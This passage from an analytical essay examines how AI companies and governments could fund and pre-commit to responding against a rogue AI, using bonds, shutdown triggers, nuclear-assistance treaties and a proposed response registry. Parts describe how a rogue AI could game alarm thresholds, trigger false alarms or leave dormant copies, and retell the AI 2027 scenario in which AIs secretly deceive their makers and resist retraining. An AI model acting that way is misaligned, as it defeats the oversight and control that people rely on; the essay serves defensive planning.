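The letter is therefore very different from an assurance contract. A signatory doesn't know what it must contribute, how many others must contribute first or what happens if it contributes nothing. Much of what the letter asks would also become mandatory from 11 September under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*.

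A month earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop security tools that anyone can inspect and use. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reported that it began with 37 members, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By early August it had more than 120, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Members mostly contribute technology. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists contributions such as Nvidia's own models and a Microsoft system that finds software bugs, but no sums of money.

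In the same announcement, Nvidia also urged governments not to impose blanket restrictions on advanced open models, which users can download and run themselves. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, so restrictions could cost it business. Exame's *Nvidia lidera aliança com Microsoft e IBM para criar ferramentas abertas* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered limiting access to advanced Chinese models while Nvidia led an industry push for openness. In September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the move as a way to give competing companies neutral ground. The alliance is also drafting a scheme for members to report AI incidents confidentially and warn those affected.

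Another Linux Foundation project, Akrites, comes closer to pooled funding. Its founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have committed engineers and money to a shared team that fixes security holes in widely used open-source software.

OpenAI has made the largest published commitment, $1 billion over six months, to help organisations that run essential services but have small security budgets (Mitchell, *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders*, 4 September 2026). The programme starts in the United States and covers subsidised access to OpenAI's models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, model access and technical assistance, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

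Daybreak has two levels, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. About 2,000 organisations already use the service. Applying for subsidised access guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, according to OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

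OpenAI's commitment may cost it less than $1 billion because part of it consists of the company's own products. If a dollar's worth of model use costs 40 cents to provide, for example, $500 million of credits costs OpenAI $200 million. The programme may also win customers, since a water company that builds its defences around Daybreak will have to pay for it when the subsidy ends. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026) compared OpenAI's related programme for security companies to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had shared its Mythos model. Nvidia, which has its own interest in the matter, warns that restricting open models would leave defenders dependent on a few closed providers.

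A utility can use donated tools whatever the donor's motives, but these motives affect what companies offer. Access to a model advertises the company that made it, while cutting off a paying customer's servers or clearing a rogue AI from strangers' machines brings in little new business. Depending on one provider would also be dangerous if that provider's own AI had escaped and the company had to shut down its models.

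OpenAI could have used its money to persuade other developers to contribute. Suppose it had promised another $1 billion only if four rivals each gave the same amount. A rival that expected the other three to agree would know that refusing would cost the common defence $5 billion. It would gain by paying if each dollar spent on that defence were worth more than 20 cents to it. If it gave alone, each dollar would have to be worth more than a full dollar to it. Any of the four could still have blocked the deal by refusing.

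## Committing in advance to respond

Money raised before an incident does little good if the companies that promised help back out once it starts. A company may sincerely promise engineers and servers, then want to keep them for itself when the incident comes.

Suppose ten similar companies expect a rogue AI to attack one of them, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Help from the other nine would cost each of them £1 million and save the victim £30 million. Before the attack, each company has a one-in-ten chance of gaining £30 million and a nine-in-ten chance of paying £1 million, so an agreement to help is worth £2.1 million to it on average, and all ten have good reason to sign. Once the attack has begun, the nine companies that weren't attacked know that they will only pay, which gives them a reason to break the agreement.

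### What makes a promise believable

A promise is credible if whoever made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. Expecting further incidents can give a company enough reason to do so. If the other companies would exclude it for refusing to help, refusing would save it £1 million now and cost it £2.1 million at the next attack. It should therefore keep its promise if it thinks another attack is more likely than not. The threat of exclusion works for ordinary break-ins, but works badly for an incident so severe that nobody expects the agreement to survive it.

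A party can also change its own future incentives. During the Cold War, the United States kept troops in West Germany, where a Soviet invasion would have killed Americans within hours. Their presence made the American promise to fight more believable than it would have been under Article 5 alone, which lets each ally decide what help to give.

A company could instead deposit a bond, which it forfeits if it fails to act. Suppose that helping would cost the company $50 million and bring it $30 million of protection, leaving a $20 million gap for the bond to cover. If the others would have an even chance of proving that it broke its promise, the bond must be more than $40 million. If the promise is so vague that they could prove a breach only one time in ten, the bond must be more than $200 million. A clear trigger that outsiders can observe therefore allows a much smaller bond. A third party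 should hold the money, since a government that badly needs the company's cooperation may hesitate to punish it. The forfeited bond could pay to replace the company's help.

The agreement should also name who will respond, to avoid the volunteer's dilemma, and a deputy in case the first choice is under attack. Both need authority to act. If a rogue AI's copies double every two hours, there will be 64 times as many after twelve hours, which is too long for an engineer who finds it on a customer's account to wait for lawyers and executives to approve suspending the account. Regular drills would expose such delays before a real attack. They would also show the other parties that the promised staff and machines exist.

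### Agreeing on when to act

A company that keeps its promise to respond can still act too late if it decides for itself when the danger is serious enough. Suppose that shutting down a data centre costs 2 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the AI inside is out of control. If the probability of that is *q*, the shutdown prevents an expected loss of 100*q*, so it is worthwhile for the group once *q* passes 2 per cent. The provider that owns the data centre bears 1.5 of the cost but would suffer only 10 of the loss, so it waits until 10*q* is more than 1.5, when *q* passes 15 per cent.

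The table divides the remaining cost and loss between the provider's customers and everyone else. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cost of the shutdown | Loss if nobody acts | Wants a shutdown above | Cost if split in proportion to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1.5 | 10 | 15% | 0.2 |
| Its customers | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 85 | 0% | 1.7 |
| All together | 2 | 100 | 2% | 2 |

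If the probability is 10 per cent, the provider does nothing, and the group faces an expected loss of 10 when a shutdown would cost 2. Letting everyone else decide would be no better, because they pay nothing for a shutdown and would demand one on the slightest suspicion. If the parties split the cost in proportion to what each stands to lose, as in the last column, they all want to act once the probability reaches 2 per cent. The others would then have to pay the provider 1.3 and its customers 0.4 each time it shut down under the agreement.

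Nobody can observe a probability, so the parties also have to agree on signs that stand in for it, such as a copy of a developer's model running on a server that the developer doesn't control. They haven't done so yet. RAND's 2025 report on losing control of AI found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among AI companies' safety frameworks. A sign that is easy to verify can still be a bad choice if it comes late, as the deaths that triggered the World Bank's pandemic bonds did.

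### False alarms

If defenders shut down a data centre whenever the chance of disaster reaches 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 shutdowns at that threshold will be false alarms. The policy is sensible, but each false alarm will annoy customers and make the next shutdown harder to justify. The parties would need to explain this to the public beforehand and compensate those who lose money.

They can also make fewer mistakes by checking a second warning sign. Suppose that one suspicious incident in 1,000 is a real escape, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of real escapes and 1 per cent of other incidents. When the sign appears, the chance of a real escape is about 8 per cent, so about eleven in twelve shutdowns will be unnecessary. If a second, independent sign that is just as reliable also appears, the chance rises to 89 per cent. The table shows the average loss per 1,000 incidents under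 each policy, counting a shutdown as 2 and a disaster as 100.

| Policy | Shutdowns | Escapes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shut down | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Shut down on the first sign | 10.9 | 0.1 | 32 |
| Shut down only if both signs appear | 0.9 | 0.19 | 21 |

Waiting for the second sign is better if the check is almost immediate, but acting on the first is better if a rogue AI could do more than about 14 per cent of its damage during the wait. Where possible, defenders could pause the suspicious machines on the first sign and shut them down on the second.

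American stock exchanges use a similar pause, stopping trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, as it did four times in March 2020. No official has to take the blame for stopping the market, since everyone knew the rule beforehand. China introduced its own version in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. A rogue AI might also change its behaviour if it knew what would trigger a response.

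### Triggers that a rogue AI could exploit

A rogue AI could set off alarms deliberately. If each false alarm took a data centre offline for 15 minutes and the AI could cause one every hour, it would remove a quarter of that data centre's capacity without breaking in. It would probably aim first at the machines running the defenders' AI systems. An AI that knew the threshold for a response could also stay just below it, for example by running 900 copies if the threshold were 1,000.

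Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses this kind of problem to separate two sorts of incident. In an accidental one, such as a crowd of AI agents trading too fast for people to follow, the trouble stops once somebody breaks the connection between them. Automatic circuit-breakers suit these incidents, and he thinks companies and governments could install them now at low political cost. In an adversarial incident, the AI adapts to whatever the defenders do. Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation instead, with somebody authorising each step. He sorts the measures into three classes:

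| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular targets, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Cutting networks and computing power, with an international response |
| 2 | Shutting down power supplies and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

A rogue AI belongs in the adversarial group, but requiring approval for every step would bring back the delay that automatic triggers are meant to remove. A reasonable compromise would make the mildest measures automatic for an hour or so and require approval to extend them or take stronger ones. The agreement could also limit how much of the defenders' capacity an automatic rule may take offline at once. Because some signs are easier to fake than others, the agreement could also require confirmation from two organisations that don't share a network. Keeping the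 exact thresholds secret from the public would make them harder to evade, though every party must know them to check that the others have complied.

Defenders also need to agree on when a shutdown ends. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI may leave dormant copies behind, so relaxing the measures before anyone has removed the AI completely would leave defenders facing the same threat again. The company whose servers are off will want to end the shutdown before the others do.

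### What governments promised after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One of them, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect only a month later. It requires a country whose accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border to notify the countries at risk immediately, but it doesn't fine a country for staying silent.

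The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers help. A country can ask any other party for assistance, wherever the accident began. The country that receives the request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Most of the treaty removes reasons for refusing:

- Each country names a contact who is available at all times.
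- The country that asked for help directs the operation on its own territory, while the visitors keep day-to-day charge of their own staff and equipment.
- The helper may offer its services free or ask for its costs back.
- The country that asked can't sue the helper, deals with other people's claims against it, and pays compensation if its staff die or it loses equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct.
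- Both sides keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed assistance.

Countries can opt out of some of these protections when they join. An agreement among AI companies could copy most of them. A cloud provider would be more willing to let a rival's engineers into its data centre if they had to keep its secrets, and the engineers would be more willing to come if nobody could sue them for an honest mistake. But the treaty depends on somebody asking for help, and a company that wanted to hide that it had lost control of its AI might not ask.

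The treaty also requires countries to tell the IAEA, within their means, which experts and equipment they could lend. Since 2000 they have been able to do this by registering with its Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Only 43 countries had registered by March 2024, according to Gulf Today (2024). That is roughly a third of the countries in the treaty, since the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 128 parties, including four international organisations. Many of the rest have no nuclear industry and little to lend, so the gap overstates their reluctance. More countries take part in exercises than register, and one exercise in 2021 involved more than 75 countries and 12 international organisations.

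The IAEA holds another kind of exercise every year. PreventionWeb describes the one in March 2019, in which organisers sent participants invented emergencies over three days. Participants first notified the IAEA, and some then practised requesting help. The network has also responded to a real emergency, supplying Ukraine with equipment to keep its nuclear plants safe since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to the IAEA. But helping Ukraine served many governments' wider aims, so it is weak evidence of what they would do for a country they cared less about.

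### Help for hacked companies

American electricity companies have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and the company that receives the crews normally pays for them. Storms come every year, so a company that refuses to help may soon need help itself. After a national exercise in 2015, the industry set up a similar scheme for cyberattacks, called Cyber Mutual Assistance. Members sign a confidentiality agreement and can ask one another for specialists, but no member has to send any.

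When a hurricane hits Florida, crews in Ohio are free to help. A rogue AI could attack both places on the same day, and every company would then keep its specialists at home. In the example of the ten companies, an agreement is worth having because only one of them needs help; if all ten did, none could spare any specialists.

The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve avoids this by paying outsiders. Created by the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, it consists of private security companies contracted to help governments, EU bodies and some associated countries during serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs it with €36 million over three years. If nobody needs the companies' help, they can spend the prepaid time on preventive work, such as testing a hospital's defences.

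| Scheme | Who must come | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance treaty | Nobody, though a country must answer promptly | The helper, or the country that asked |
| Cyber Mutual Assistance | Nobody | In the storm schemes it builds on, normally the company that receives help |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Companies under contract | The EU |

The Reserve comes closest to a binding promise because its responders have a contract and expect payment. But its budget, split equally, would give each of the 27 member countries only about €440,000 a year, so it couldn't help many of them at once. It also buys specialists' time, while the scarcest resource against a rogue AI might be the developer's knowledge of the system, or a cloud provider's consent to switch off its own machines. A reserve for AI incidents would need contracts with AI developers and cloud providers too.

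### Plans for losing control of an AI

Defenders can commit in advance to a response plan only if one exists. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) called the US government's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but said it does not specify how the government would carry it out or under what authority.

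RAND's report recommends that AI developers write clear rules for escalating an incident, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. It warns that these measures may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) try to define loss of control over AI. They reviewed 130 works, found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare, and drew up three categories. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. They warn that without shared terms, people may raise undue alarm over minor incidents and miss the early signs of serious ones.

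These categories would help defenders match a response to the damage, but they are less useful as triggers. July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a deviation, and so might the first hours of a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues leave it to later research to determine which deviations are warnings of something worse and what response each should trigger. They call for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but don't design any. Most of their practical advice is about limiting what an AI can do before anything goes wrong.

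Gruetzemacher adds that preparing for the side effects of a shutdown makes leaders more likely to order one. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would reduce the harm. In the data-centre example, cutting the harm from 2 to 1 would lower the group's threshold from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. These supplies are also useful in storms and ordinary blackouts, so governments have other reasons to pay for them.

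### A registry of responses

Even good plans may clash if each company keeps its own to itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which AI developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would tell one another beforehand what they would do. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of scenarios. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable.
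2. Each organisation files a plan that states what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it has set aside. The plans follow a standard format and carry a date.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes. The scenarios can be widely available, but only the authority and the organisations concerned see the detailed plans.
4. Organisations with good plans may get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. They may also post bonds, which they lose if their trigger occurs and they don't act.
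5. Drills and real incidents show what went wrong, and the panel revises the scenarios.

In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider plans to suspend any account running an escaped model as soon as the developer explains how to recognise it, but the developer's plan doesn't include preparing that explanation. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but anyone reading both in the registry would see that they fail together.

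Mengesha supports the proposal with Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on uncertain targets. He argues that uncertainty about what others will do undermines cooperation just as uncertainty about the target does, so revealing defenders' plans should help. The experiment only partly supports this, because its players could already make pledges and still failed when the target was too uncertain. A registry would therefore help more if it also gave defenders a better estimate of how much computing power they had to cut off.

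Bonds have a further problem if each organisation chooses its own trigger. The provider in the data-centre example would file a threshold of 15 per cent and keep its bond while the group suffered. The authority would have to set minimum triggers, or mark down plans that call for action too late.

Mengesha acknowledges several other weaknesses. The scenarios could be too narrow to cover a real incident, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations might mistake a filed plan for readiness, or describe responses they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Companies could pressure the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, while officials could add others to expand their own powers. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because vagueness gives them room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

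Unfunded plans are the most likely of these failures, judging by how often governments and companies have underfunded joint defences. An unannounced drill would be a good test. The authority could ask a company to produce its promised engineers within two hours, or to free the servers it had set aside, and withhold the benefits if it couldn't. Such drills cost money, and the cheapest version of the registry would have no bonds or benefits. Mengesha says this version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. He argues that it is better to start with an imperfect scheme than to wait for a perfect one. That is probably right if everyone understands that the early plans are not guarantees.

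### Governments that won't give up control

A government may refuse to let foreigners decide when to shut down its data centres. A commitment to respond may not require this, since under the nuclear treaties a country that asks for help stays in charge on its own territory. Mengesha expects rivalry to rule out a single global scheme for now, and suggests starting with national registries or agreements between two countries, using procedures that could later fit together. Chatham House, a British research institute, says that international organisations can prepare some measures without waiting for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

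These approaches leave countries free to break their promises, so each will want to check on the others. *AI 2040*, the July 2026 plan from Kokotajlo and his co-authors, would have each country regulate its own companies while the others verify what they do. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the plan treats this as feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China needn't wait for cheat-proof technology, because auditors with full access to the main AI companies could do the checking. Both proposals aim to slow AI development, but similar inspections could confirm that a country had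 set aside the computing power it promised for defence, though they couldn't make the country use it for anyone else.

### An AI that enforces the agreement

In the less bleak of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on an AI to enforce a treaty between them. By July 2028, each country has a superhuman AI. The American one, Safer-4, seems to share its makers' goals, while the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, secretly doesn't. The two AIs don't trust each other, so they jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries then replace their chips in stages, so that neither gains by backing out midway. The new chips can run only treaty-abiding AIs. The countries don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips run the new AIs, a country that attacked the other would first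 have to defeat its own machines.

An AI like this would solve the problem of the ten companies. It couldn't back out on the day of the attack to save the £1 million, and it could act in seconds. But people would have to be sure that it was enforcing the agreement they thought they had made, and in the scenario they aren't. The public treaty is a decoy for a private bargain in which the two AIs divide the resources of space. DeepCent-2, which would gladly have betrayed the Chinese population, tells China's leaders only about the decoy. In the scenario's other ending, both sides' AIs are misaligned. They strike a similar compromise, also called Consensus-1, and the mechanism again binds them to each other, but humanity doesn't survive.

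Consensus-1's promise is credible because nobody can overrule or retrain the system, but that also makes the system dangerous. It is already beyond human control, and if its makers got its goals slightly wrong, it would be a rogue AI with most of the world's chips. Countries able to verify its goals would have solved much of the problem that made a rogue AI likely.

A more modest system could have authority over only a few specific actions. For example, it might suspend listed servers for an hour when two named organisations both report the agreed signs. The program would need little intelligence and would be simple enough for engineers from every party to inspect. Its owners could still switch it off, so it would be a less reliable commitment than Consensus-1. But if switching it off immediately alerted the other parties and forfeited a bond, an owner could break its commitment only openly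 and at a financial loss.
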